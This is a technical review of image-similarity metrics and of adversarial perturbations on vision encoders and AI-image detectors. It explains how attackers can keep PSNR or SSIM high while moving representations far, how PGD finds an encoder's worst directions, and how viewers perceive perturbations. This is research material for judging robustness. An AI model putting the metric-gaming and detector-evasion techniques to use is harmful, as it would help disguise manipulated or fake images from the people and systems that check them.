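| 16/255 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 0.954 | 0.22 |

SSIM depends on where the noise lies as well as how strong it is, so an attacker can raise SSIM without making the perturbation any smaller. For example, a picture that is half textured and half flat, with noise of 8/255 everywhere, has an SSIM of about 0.76. If the attacker removes the noise from the flat half and doubles its variance in the textured half, which takes changes of about 11/255, SSIM rises to 0.99 while PSNR stays at 30.1 decibels.

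### Averages over windows and pictures

Averaging over windows discards the location of the damage. A picture has an SSIM of 0.95 if every window scores 0.95, but also if 5 per cent of the windows score 0 and the rest score 1.

Because PSNR is logarithmic, averaging it over a set of pictures can give a different result from averaging the squared errors and then converting to PSNR. If one attacked picture has a PSNR of 30 decibels and another has 50, their average PSNR is 40. But their average squared error corresponds to 33 decibels, because the worse picture contributes nearly all the error. The two methods agree only when all the pictures have the same error, as they do when every attack uses its full L2 budget.

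Average PSNR and SSIM also depend on which pictures are included. Tran and colleagues averaged only over successful attacks on pictures that the classifier had originally got right. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) also defines its average SSIM over successful attacks only. Including failures can raise the scores of an attack that barely changes most pictures. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of attacking classifiers through a diffusion model. The version with the highest PSNR and SSIM, 24.5 decibels and 0.72, was the weakest attack and left the classifiers 80 per cent accurate on average. Another version, with 23.3 decibels and 0.68, cut their accuracy to 21 per cent.

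### How implementations differ

Different implementations of SSIM can give different values for the same pair of images. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared widely used implementations and found that, on one collection of 3,000 distorted images, the rank correlation between SSIM and viewers' ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 depending on the implementation.

*Image Thresholding* (2026) computes SSIM with the default window of the Python library scikit-image, which is 7 pixels wide. According to *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on structural similarity for simulation data, users must change two of the library's settings, including the one for Gaussian weights, to match the original SSIM. A wider window usually includes more of the image's own variation, which raises s and therefore the SSIM score.

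**Data range.** The constants depend on L, so a wrong range can greatly change the score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the software uses L = 255, C₂ becomes 58.5, and the flat window with noise of 8/255 scores above 0.9999 instead of 0.53. Guo and colleagues print the constants as 0.01 and 0.03, without the squares. On a scale from 0 to 1, those values would give the same window a score of 0.97. A wrong range can also make the score too low. *Bayesian multi-exposure image fusion for robust high dynamic range ptychography* (2024) sets L to the difference between the largest and smallest values in the two pictures. For a low-contrast picture with values between 0.3 and 0.7, this would lower the flat window's score to 0.26.

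PSNR has a similar problem with its peak. Tran and colleagues define the peak as the brightest value in the original image rather than the top of the scale. Both definitions give the same PSNR if the image contains a value at the top of the scale. If its brightest value is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, their definition gives a PSNR 1.9 decibels lower.

**Colour.** Some software computes SSIM on each colour channel, and some only on luminance, a weighted sum of about 0.30 red, 0.59 green and 0.11 blue. Raising red and blue by 8 steps and lowering green by 6 changes luminance by only 0.2 of a step. If an attacker does this at some pixels and the reverse at the rest, the luminance SSIM stays above 0.999 even in a flat window, while the PSNR over all three channels is 30.8 decibels.

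**Resizing.** The original recommendation for SSIM is to shrink larger pictures until their shorter side is 256 pixels. Several common implementations, including those in scikit-image and TensorFlow, skip this step. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the fine noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block into one pixel cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter and raises the flat window's score at 8/255 from 0.53 to 0.82. A 512 × 512 picture can therefore have a much higher SSIM with resizing than without it.

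### MS-SSIM

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) uses this effect deliberately. It computes the combined contrast and structure term at five sizes, each half the width and height of the one before, and the luminance term only at the smallest size. It then multiplies the results:

MS-SSIM = l₅^w₅ · cs₁^w₁ · cs₂^w₂ · cs₃^w₃ · cs₄^w₄ · cs₅^w₅

Here csⱼ is the combined term averaged over the picture at size j, and l₅ is the luminance term at the smallest size. The standard exponents from largest to smallest size are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, so the full-size picture, where fine noise is strongest, has the least weight. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested one implementation that uses only four sizes and another that can add the terms instead of multiplying them.

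For independent pixel noise of 8/255 on a nearly flat picture with s = 0.01 at every size, the five terms that MS-SSIM combines are about 0.53, 0.82, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00. MS-SSIM is then 0.90, while ordinary SSIM is 0.53. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that showed a similar gap, with an SSIM of 0.68 and an MS-SSIM of 0.90 on the same pictures. An MS-SSIM of 0.90 is therefore weaker evidence of a small change than an SSIM of 0.90.

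### Values in published attacks

The following results come from attacks on classifiers. Their PSNR and SSIM values also help in judging an attack on an encoder, because both metrics depend only on the original and perturbed images.

| Source | Attack and limit | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | L2 budget of 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 0.993–0.995 |
| Tran and colleagues | L-infinity budget of 7.7/255, CIFAR-10 | 30.8–31.3 | 0.953–0.958 |
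| Tran and colleagues | L-infinity budget of 3.8/255, ImageNet | 36.8–37.3 | 0.965–0.971 |
| Shaar and colleagues | six existing attacks without a diffusion model, at their recommended settings | 24.9–27.8 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Shaar and colleagues | their own attack through the SD-VAE, with a penalty above 16/255 | 18.8–22.3 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Chen and colleagues | edits made with a diffusion model, no limit on pixel changes | 18.0–24.5 | 0.57–0.72 |

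The CIFAR-10 results show how much SSIM depends on the images. At a perturbation of nearly 8/255, the score is above 0.95, compared with 0.53 for a flat window. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so an 11-pixel window covers about a third of the width, and few windows are flat.

Demchenko and colleagues measured an SSIM of about 0.96 at 3/255, which lies between the noise formula's values for that budget, 0.998 for the textured window and 0.89 for the flat one. Protective perturbations typically have a budget of 16/255, for which the guaranteed minimum PSNR is only 24.0 decibels.

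The floor can also show that an attack exceeded its budget. Shaar and colleagues set their limit at 16/255, but their average PSNR was 22.3, 22.0 or 18.8 decibels, depending on the classifier used to compute the perturbation. All three are below the floor of 24.0 decibels, so many colour values must have changed by more than 16 steps. Adding the penalty on larger changes to the basic version of the attack raised the PSNR only from 19.9 to 20.2 decibels. Part of the error comes from the SD-VAE, since encoding and decoding a clean picture with it already gives a PSNR of 26.0 decibels and an SSIM of 0.84.

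Chen and colleagues provide a reference point for the low end of the scale. One method they compare generates a new picture of the same class instead of editing the original. The new picture shares little with the original except its subject, and the average PSNR between them is 9.1 decibels and the average SSIM is 0.18. An SSIM of 0.6 is well above that but far below what small pixel budgets produce.

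Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Both recent papers tested DiffAttack, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.5 decibels and an SSIM of 0.66, while Shaar and colleagues measured 22.6 to 23.3 decibels and 0.74 to 0.76. Differences in image size, SSIM settings or the classifiers used to compute the attack could explain why SSIM differs by almost 0.1 when PSNR differs by less than one decibel.

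## Why a high PSNR or SSIM does not bound the latent shift

PSNR and SSIM are computed from the images alone, so a pair of images has the same scores whichever encoder processes it, but the latent shift can differ greatly between encoders. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) used five encoders to process 15 pairs of clean and attacked images, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the clean and attacked vectors for each patch. The average over a picture's patches was 0.13 to 0.18 in DINOv2 and about 0.05 in a CLIP model. Part of the difference comes from resolution, since this CLIP model divides a picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and DINOv2 used a 37 × 37 grid. But resolution is a property of the encoder, so PSNR and SSIM can't reflect it.

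For any two different images, one can construct an encoder that places their representations as far apart as one likes. Therefore, no formula based only on PSNR and SSIM can bound the latent shift for every encoder.

### The missing constant

A cap requires one number from the encoder, its Lipschitz constant L. This is the largest possible ratio of latent shift to input distance over a stated region of images. If the region contains both x and x + δ, the link between PSNR and the length of δ gives

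‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ = L · √n · 10^(−PSNR/20)

where n is again the number of colour values in the image. For a 256 × 256 colour picture at 40 decibels, the right-hand side is 4.4 L. The shift is then at most 0.44 if L is 0.1, but it could be as large as 440 if L is 100. Every tenfold increase in L takes another 20 decibels of PSNR to keep the same guarantee.

Ordinary encoders have a finite Lipschitz constant L over the range of valid pixel values, so the latent shift is at most L times the length of the perturbation, but this bound may be too loose to be useful. Any attack gives a lower limit on L, because the ratio of shift to perturbation length that it achieves can't exceed L. An upper limit needs a proof that covers every image in that range.

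A useful encoder can't have an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant L either. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) gives an argument for this. If a head's output changes at an average rate ρ as the image moves in some direction, and the head has Lipschitz constant K, then the encoder's output must change at an average rate of at least ρ/K in that direction, because the head can amplify a change by at most a factor of K. Training can reduce an encoder's sensitivity in directions that a task doesn't need, but not in all directions at once.

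SSIM gives an even weaker cap on the latent shift than PSNR, because a high SSIM allows a much larger perturbation. Darkening an all-white image from 1 to 0.75 gives an SSIM of 0.96 but a PSNR of only 12 decibels. For a 256 × 256 colour image, this change has an L2 norm of 111, compared with 4.4 for a perturbation with a PSNR of 40 decibels. If SSIM is the only score available, the Lipschitz bound has to allow for perturbations this large.

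### Directions that an encoder amplifies

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. To see why an attack comes near it and random noise does not, consider a perturbation small enough for the latent shift to be close to Jδ. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J provides a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of images, each with a singular value τ₁ ≥ τ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A perturbation of length r along vᵢ moves the representation by τᵢr. For any other perturbation,

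‖Jδ‖² = τ₁²(v₁·δ)² + τ₂²(v₂·δ)² + …

For a fixed length of δ, the shift is largest when δ lies along v₁, where it equals τ₁‖δ‖. Over a region without gaps, L is the largest τ₁ in the region.

A random direction spreads its length over all n directions. Each (v·δ)² is then ‖δ‖²/n on average, which gives

average of ‖Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² · (τ₁² + τ₂² + …) / n = ‖δ‖² · ‖J‖²_F / n

The squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. A random perturbation of length 1 therefore produces a root-mean-square shift of ‖J‖_F/√n. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for random directions within a chosen subspace. The paper applies it to an image generator, but the algebra is the same for an encoder. For noise that is not vanishingly small, *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* adds a correction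 that grows with the fourth power of the noise level.

Writing the perturbation's length in terms of PSNR gives a typical shift under random noise of ‖J‖_F · 10^(−PSNR/20). For one encoder and one image, PSNR therefore predicts, up to a constant, how far small random noise will move the representation. But an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, so a high PSNR does not guarantee a small latent shift under attack, even if tests with random noise suggest that it does.

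The ratio between the largest shift and the typical one is τ₁√n/‖J‖_F. If the encoder outputs d numbers, with d no larger than n, J has at most d nonzero singular values, none larger than τ₁, so the ratio is at least √(n/d). For a 256 × 256 colour picture, the worst direction is at least 16 times as effective as a random one on a pooled vector of 768 numbers, and at least 6.9 times as effective on the 4,096 numbers of the SD-VAE. The patch vectors of the base-size DINOv2 contain as many numbers as the picture, so the bound is only 1 and the ratio depends on how unequal the singular values are.

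Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, estimated the leading singular values of 26 encoders on ImageNet pictures. The values fell rapidly in CLIP, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder MAE, so a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They summarised each spectrum by its effective rank, (Στ)²/Στ², which is 1 if one singular value dominates and equals the number of values if they are all equal. The effective rank was 28.8 for Barlow Twins, an encoder trained to make its output coordinates uncorrelated, 24.2 for the base-size DINOv2, 20.8 for a base-size CLIP and 14.1 for a large ConvNeXt classifier. On noise images, training lowered the effective rank of all 26 encoders, from an average of 30.9 to 18.4.

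Chung and Kim wanted to predict whether an encoder represents which shape is in which position, not how well it resists attack. The effective rank also stays the same if every singular value grows tenfold, so it can't be used to estimate L. It does suggest that training makes random noise a less representative test, because the gap between the worst direction and a random one widens as sensitivity concentrates in fewer directions.

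### How an attack finds the worst direction

For a small perturbation, the gradient that PGD follows is close to 2JᵀJδ. Multiplying δ by JᵀJ multiplies its component along each vᵢ by τᵢ². If τ₁ is three times τ₂, each multiplication increases the first component ninefold relative to the second. Repeated multiplication therefore turns almost any random starting point towards v₁. This is the power method, and a latent attack with an L2 budget performs a version of it at every step.

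The attacker doesn't need to store J, because automatic differentiation computes products with J and Jᵀ directly. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) calculated that storing the Jacobian of one early layer of a classifier for a batch of 64 images would take about 30 terabytes. On the generator that Zhang and colleagues tested, multiplying by JᵀJ took 1.3 seconds, about four times as long as running the generator's network once.

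The power method also has a version for L-infinity budgets, where the best perturbation usually differs from v₁. For an encoder with a single output z = w·x, the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Khrulkov and Oseledets adapted the method to find single perturbations that fool a classifier on many pictures. Larger singular values did not reliably lead to more errors. Among four layers of the classifier VGG-19, the layer with the smallest singular value (785) gave the perturbation that changed the most labels (60 per cent), while the layer with the largest (3,064) gave one that changed 52 per cent. Layers differ in scale, so their singular values are not strictly comparable, but the result is another reason not to equate a shift in the representation with damage to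 a task.

This analysis is exact only for small perturbations. At ordinary budgets, J changes as PGD modifies the image, so later steps can follow directions that can't be identified from J at the original image.

### One encoder and equal scores

One example is a linear encoder that maps a 256 × 256 greyscale picture, with n = 65,536 pixels, to one number z = w·x. The weights alternate between +1/256 and −1/256 in a chessboard pattern. The Jacobian is w, whose only singular value is ‖w‖ = 1, so L = 1 everywhere.

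Take a uniform mid-grey picture and change every pixel by 2/255 up or down. If the changes follow the signs of w, they form a chessboard too, and every pixel adds to the shift:

65,536 · (1/256) · (2/255) = 2.0

If the changes instead form vertical stripes one pixel wide, half of them match the signs of w and half are opposite. Their contributions cancel, so z doesn't move.

Both patterns give a PSNR of 42.1 decibels, since every squared error is (2/255)². They also give the same SSIM. In every 11 × 11 window, both have a mean of almost exactly zero, the same variance, and no correlation with the uniform picture, and the window's score depends only on these quantities. Two such patterns would also score the same on a textured picture if both were uncorrelated with it in each window.

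Random signs produce a root-mean-square shift of about 0.008, which is 1/256 of the attack's. Running more random trials would not help much. To reach even half of the attack's shift, the random signs would have to agree with w far more often than expected by chance, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is below 1 in 10^3,500. PGD's sign step pushes every pixel towards the worst pattern from the first iteration, because the gradient here is always a multiple of w.

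| Change to the mid-grey picture | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2/255, following the signs of w | 42.1 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| ±2/255, vertical stripes | 42.1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ±2/255, random signs | 42.1 | 0.94 | about 0.008 |
| every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The Lipschitz bound at 42.1 decibels is 1 · 256 · 10^(−42.1/20) = 2.0. The attack reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible without more information about the perturbation, even though the stripes have the same scores and do not shift the latent.

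### Large pixel changes with small latent shifts

The last row of the table shows that a change can lower PSNR sharply without shifting the latent. The chessboard has as many positive weights as negative ones, so brightening the whole picture does not change z at all, even though it lowers PSNR to 20 decibels. Ranking these four changes by PSNR would put the harmless brightening last and tie the attack with the stripes.

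Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels has a similar effect. Suppose a textured window has a standard deviation of 0.2, and after the move its pixels correlate with the originals at 0.8. If the mean and variance stay the same, the squared error is 2 · 0.2² · (1 − 0.8) = 0.016, so the PSNR is 18.0 decibels and the SSIM is 0.80. An encoder that applies the same filter at every position and averages the responses would give the same output, apart from edge effects. Encoders that cut the picture into fixed patches are not exactly invariant, because each patch now contains slightly different pixels. Their patch vectors may change more than the pooled vector.

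Measurements suggest that a trained encoder's output can also change little when pixels change a lot. In Chung and Kim's test, the encoder had to match a picture of simple shapes to another with the same arrangement but no colours in common. The DINOv2 and MAE embeddings of such pairs often had a cosine similarity above 0.97. Changing a shape from pure red to pure blue alters two of its three colour values by the full range, so if the shapes fill a tenth of the picture, the PSNR is about 11.8 decibels. But similarities were equally high for pictures with the wrong arrangement. Some of this apparent stability is therefore a failure to represent the arrangement, so a small latent shift is not always desirable.

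Pulfer and colleagues found that heavy blur barely lowered the accuracy of a DINOv2 classifier. This fits the same pattern, though accuracy measures the latent shift only indirectly.

### Evidence from variational autoencoders

Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, carried out the singular-direction analysis for VAEs. With one Jacobian for the encoder's mean μ and another for its standard deviation σ, they defined the matrix

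G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

G is a pullback metric, meaning that it measures a change to the input by the latent change that results. For a small perturbation δ, δᵀGδ is the squared change in the means plus the squared change in the standard deviations, which equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked posteriors. Khan and Storkey proved that the most damaging small perturbation of a given L2 length lies along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue.

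They then took a single step along that eigenvector on images of handwritten digits, clothing and faces. The attacked images looked much like the originals, but their reconstructions were clearly different.

To compare models, they computed the spectral radius of G, which is its largest eigenvalue. It equals the square of the largest latent shift per unit of perturbation length, so it measures sensitivity without depending on a particular attack. They trained 50 β-VAEs on the digits and 50 on the clothing, with β from 0.01 to 10. A higher β pulls the latent distribution more strongly towards a standard Gaussian during training. The spectral radius fell as β rose, so a perturbation with a fixed length, and hence a fixed PSNR, could move the representation much further in a model with a small β than in one with a large β.

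Khan and Storkey also plotted the latent shift against step size and found much larger shifts at small β. That comparison is harder to interpret because their formula for the attacked image multiplies the step by the eigenvalue. If the experiments followed the formula, the more sensitive models also received longer perturbations.

Khan and Storkey's other score, the entropy −Σλ log λ over the eigenvalues λ of G, has a similar problem. They interpret a high value as a sign that a few directions dominate, which is the reverse of the usual interpretation. When eigenvalues add up to 1, entropy is highest if they are all equal. For example, it is 0.69 for two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Their printed formula doesn't rescale the eigenvalues to add up to 1, so the fall in entropy at high β may only mean that the eigenvalues became smaller.

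Reducing the spectral radius by raising β also blurs the reconstructions, presumably because the encoder retains less of the picture. Khan and Storkey reduced the radius with less blurring by adding blended pictures to the training data and penalizing the encoder when the representation of a blend differed from the corresponding blend of representations.

### Attacks and noise on recent encoders

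A direct test of the argument would compare how far the whole representation shifts under an attack and under random noise of the same length. Several recent studies have run tests close to this one.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, compared adversarial perturbations with shuffled noise of the same magnitude. They froze 14 image networks, including CLIP, and trained a linear readout on each to predict the responses of visual areas in the human brain. They then attacked the predictions with an L2 budget of 5. For a 224 × 224 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, that is a PSNR of about 37.8 decibels, and in a pilot experiment with viewers, it was below the threshold for noticing noise. In one example, a photograph of a face, the attack pushed the predicted response of a face-selective area far outside its normal range. The shuffled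 noise had little or no effect, in this example or across the networks in general.

Because the readout is linear, a large change in its output means that the features changed. A small change in its output doesn't mean that the features stayed the same, since noise could move them in directions that the readout ignores. The theory also predicts the largest gap for a readout with one output, by a factor of √n, or 388 for an image of that size. The gap for the whole representation could be much smaller.

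McNeal and Ratan Murty also compared the most sensitive directions of different networks. For ordinarily trained networks, the cosine similarity between these directions was close to zero. The worst-case perturbation for one encoder is therefore not much more effective than a random one against another, even though the image pair and its PSNR are the same.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) measured CLIP's features directly and found that attacked images had the lowest cosine similarity to the clean features and the greatest Euclidean distance from them, while clean images with weak noise stayed close. The attack and the noise may have differed in length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of direction. The study also found that adding weak noise moved the features of attacked images less than those of clean images. A tester who used weak noise to check for stability could therefore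 conclude that an attacked image was more stable than a clean one.

However, noise isn't harmless. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP's sensitivity to added noise to detect attacks on other classifiers. Detection worked well for attacks such as PGD, whose perturbations resemble noise, and less well for two attacks whose perturbations follow the edges in the picture. CLIP's sensitivity to noise agrees with the formula for the average shift, which is smaller than the worst case but not zero. Noise can still do far less harm than an attack with the same budget, as it did in Loughzali and colleagues' tests on a medical model.

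### Evidence from image detectors

Demchenko and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to score detectors that rely on an autoencoder. On pictures generated by Midjourney, the latent attack at 3/255 lowered AUROC to below 0.5, while SSIM was still about 0.96. The detector therefore tended to rate attacked fakes as more authentic than real photographs. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance that is lower for more similar pictures, was about 0.24.

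At the same LPIPS, the attacks generally lowered AUROC more than JPEG compression, blur and noise did, so image quality, even when measured by a learned metric, did not determine how much AUROC fell.

AUROC depends on the reconstruction as well as the representation, so these results don't measure the latent shift. Another experiment, on 100 Midjourney pictures, comes closer to measuring it. The full version of one detector includes a second score, based on how well a generator's denoising network handles the encoded picture. This score's accuracy was close to chance on clean pictures and rose as the perturbation grew, especially under the latent attack. Demchenko and colleagues attribute the improvement to representations leaving the region the generator had learned.

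*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far attacks moved the features in detectors with a trained classifier. These features are the errors left after a diffusion model reconstructs or denoises the picture, not an encoder's raw output. For each picture, the shift is the length of the change in the features divided by the length of the original features. With a pixel budget of 8/255, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 decibels, the average shift was close to 0.9 for a detector called DIRE and lower for another called LaRE². Training LaRE² on attacked pictures reduced its shift further. The shift therefore varied with the detector and its training, even though the pixel budget stayed the same. DIRE's shift is high partly because reconstruction errors are small to begin with, which makes the denominator small.

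### Scores meant only for visibility

Researchers report PSNR and SSIM to show that a perturbation is hard to see, not to describe the encoder, and they measure the attack's effect separately. This is good practice. Demchenko and colleagues use SSIM and LPIPS for visibility and AUROC for the effect. The Lipschitz argument is not an objection to using the metrics this way.

By the same argument, a picture with a high PSNR need not have nearly the same representation as the original. Suppose an archive accepts a copy of a registered picture if its PSNR is above 40 decibels, then runs an image search on the copy without checking its representation. With the linear encoder above, the archive would accept both the chessboard pattern and the stripes, but only the chessboard pattern would affect the search. PSNR would have been a fair guide if the copies differed only by random noise.

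A high PSNR or SSIM can support the claim that a change is invisible, but showing that the change moves a representation far requires a measurement on the encoder. Even for visibility, the scores can miss differences. In the detector study, the attack on the reconstruction had about the same SSIM at 3/255 as the latent attack, but its LPIPS was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack, and Demchenko and colleagues judged its perturbations easier to see.

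## Learned perceptual metrics and tests with human viewers

"Imperceptible" means that people can't see the perturbation, which PSNR and SSIM measure only indirectly. Researchers can get better evidence by computing a distance between the original and perturbed images' features in a trained network, which usually matches viewers' judgments more closely than pixel error does, or by showing the images to people and asking whether they see a difference.

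### How LPIPS works

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. To compare two pictures, a researcher passes both through a network trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG, and keeps the activations of several layers. The activations of a layer form a grid, with one vector at each position and one entry per channel in each vector. The calculation then has four steps:

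1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. At each position, subtract the second picture's vector from the first's.
3. Multiply the difference in each channel by a fixed weight.
4. Square the results, add them over channels, average over positions, and add up the layers.

In symbols,

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / WₗHₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(y))‖²

where aₗₚ is the scaled vector at position p of layer l, Wₗ and Hₗ are the width and height of the grid, and wₗ holds the channel weights.

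The weights in LPIPS were trained on human choices. Viewers saw a reference picture with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. A small network converted the two distances into a predicted choice, and training adjusted the weights until the predictions fitted the viewers' choices (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*). Both versions could be plainly distorted, so the training data contain no information about where a change first becomes visible, and no LPIPS value marks that point.

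LPIPS values also depend on the version of the metric. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) leave out the weights and take the square root of the sum, so a sum of 0.25 becomes a distance of 0.5. They found that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. Picture size also affects how well LPIPS matches viewers' ratings. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) found that the rank correlation between VGG-based LPIPS and ratings for one database of distorted pictures fell from 0.757 at 256 pixels to 0.661 at 512 pixels. An LPIPS of 0.24 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network, the version and the picture size.

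### DISTS, CIEDE2000 and FID

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a trained network, but it compares statistics of whole feature maps instead of comparing features position by position. For each map, it computes fractions like those in SSIM from the two pictures' means and their covariance, then combines the results with weights fitted to human ratings. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) note in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that DISTS also replaces the network's max pooling with a step that blurs the features, which makes it tolerant of small distortions. Two photographs of a lawn can have a low DISTS even if no blade of grass is in the same place. A low value is therefore weak evidence that someone comparing the two pictures directly would see no difference.

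CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It starts from the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. From these it derives differences in lightness (ΔL), colourfulness (ΔC) and hue (ΔH):

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ]

The divisors S adjust for how sensitive people are around the colour being compared, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. A ΔE of 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice between two plain patches side by side. Researchers apply the formula to each pixel of an attacked picture and average the results, which ignores each pixel's neighbours. Raising or lowering a mid-grey pixel by 8 steps out of 255 gives a ΔE of about 3. A uniform brightening and a fine chessboard of lighter and darker pixels therefore get almost the same score, although they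 look quite different.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. A researcher extracts features from both sets with a trained classifier, fits a Gaussian to each set's features, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices. The formula contains no information about which attacked picture belongs to which original. Suppose someone takes 10,000 photographs and presents the same photographs in shuffled order as the attacked versions. The FID is exactly 0, yet hardly any picture resembles its supposed original. A low FID can show that attacked pictures look like photographs as a group, but not that any given pair looks alike.

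### What viewers notice

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible attacks were to viewers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Viewers saw two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, then answered "same" or "different". One picture was an ImageNet photograph and the other was an attacked version of it, made against a classifier trained to resist that attack. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Viewers answered "different" for 4.1 per cent of identical pairs. The table gives the share of "different" answers for each attack.

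| Attack (small, medium and large budget) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (lengths of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 steps) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG attack, which alters the compressed form of the picture | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv, which moves pixels slightly | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv, which changes colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
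| PPGD (LPIPS of at most 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of at most 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Some "different" answers were false alarms. Assuming viewers gave that answer 4.1 per cent of the time when they saw no change, they noticed about 3 per cent of the L-infinity perturbations at 2/255, 7 per cent at 4/255 and 36 per cent at 8/255.

The L2 results show that PSNR tracks visibility only loosely. For a 224 × 224 picture, the three L2 budgets guarantee a PSNR of at least 44.3, 38.3 and 32.3 decibels. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 usually ends close to its minimum PSNR of 30.1 decibels. It changes the pixels more than the largest L2 attack does, but fewer viewers noticed it.

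LPIPS computed with AlexNet did better, correlating at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than the L2 distance. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages, with one point for each attack and budget, so it does not show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular change. PPGD and LPA are both designed to fool a classifier while keeping LPIPS below a fixed limit. At a limit of 0.5, viewers answered "different" for 9 per cent of the PPGD pairs and 27 per cent of the LPA pairs (last two rows of the table), which is a reason for some caution about LPIPS. PPGD may have stayed further below the limit, which would explain part of the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA at this limit as imperceptible, although its rate is more than six times the false-alarm rate.

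Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, gave 330 people a different task. Participants first saw examples of clean and attacked pictures, including one attacked at 8/255 and one at 1/255. They then judged whether each of 50 bird pictures had been perturbed. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they recognised more than half of those at 4/255 and over 80 per cent of those at 8/255.

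### How the task changes the answer

At 8/255, viewers noticed 39 per cent of perturbations in Laidlaw and colleagues' study and over 80 per cent in Redgrave and Czajka's. One might have expected the opposite, since Laidlaw and colleagues showed the original with the attacked picture, while Redgrave and Czajka asked about one picture at a time.

Several design differences could explain the gap. The bird study taught its participants what a perturbation looks like, and a person who has seen the grainy pattern once can search for it. Participants also saw each bird in five versions, so they could compare from memory. Viewers in the earlier study had one second per picture, which is too short to search a whole photograph. The blank screen between pictures also made changes harder to notice, because it removed the flicker that would otherwise draw attention to the changed pixels. Finally, many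 bird photographs have a smooth, out-of-focus background, where noise is easier to see than in foliage or fur.

The proportion of attacked pictures also affects the answers. In the bird study, 40 of the 50 pictures were perturbed, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have detected every attack and been right on 80 per cent of the pictures. A detection rate is informative only when compared with how often participants call clean pictures "perturbed", which is why Redgrave and Czajka included clean versions.

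People are less sensitive to very fine patterns than to somewhat coarser ones. Enlarging an image on the screen, or moving closer to it, makes each pixel cover more of the visual field, so noise that was too fine to see can become visible. A test at one size on one screen therefore doesn't support a claim about viewers who can zoom in.

The right task depends on whom the attacker has to fool. A moderator who checks uploads sees one picture without the original, and so could miss a perturbation that a photographer would find. A photographer who suspects that someone has altered their work can open both files side by side, enlarge them and switch between them for as long as they like.

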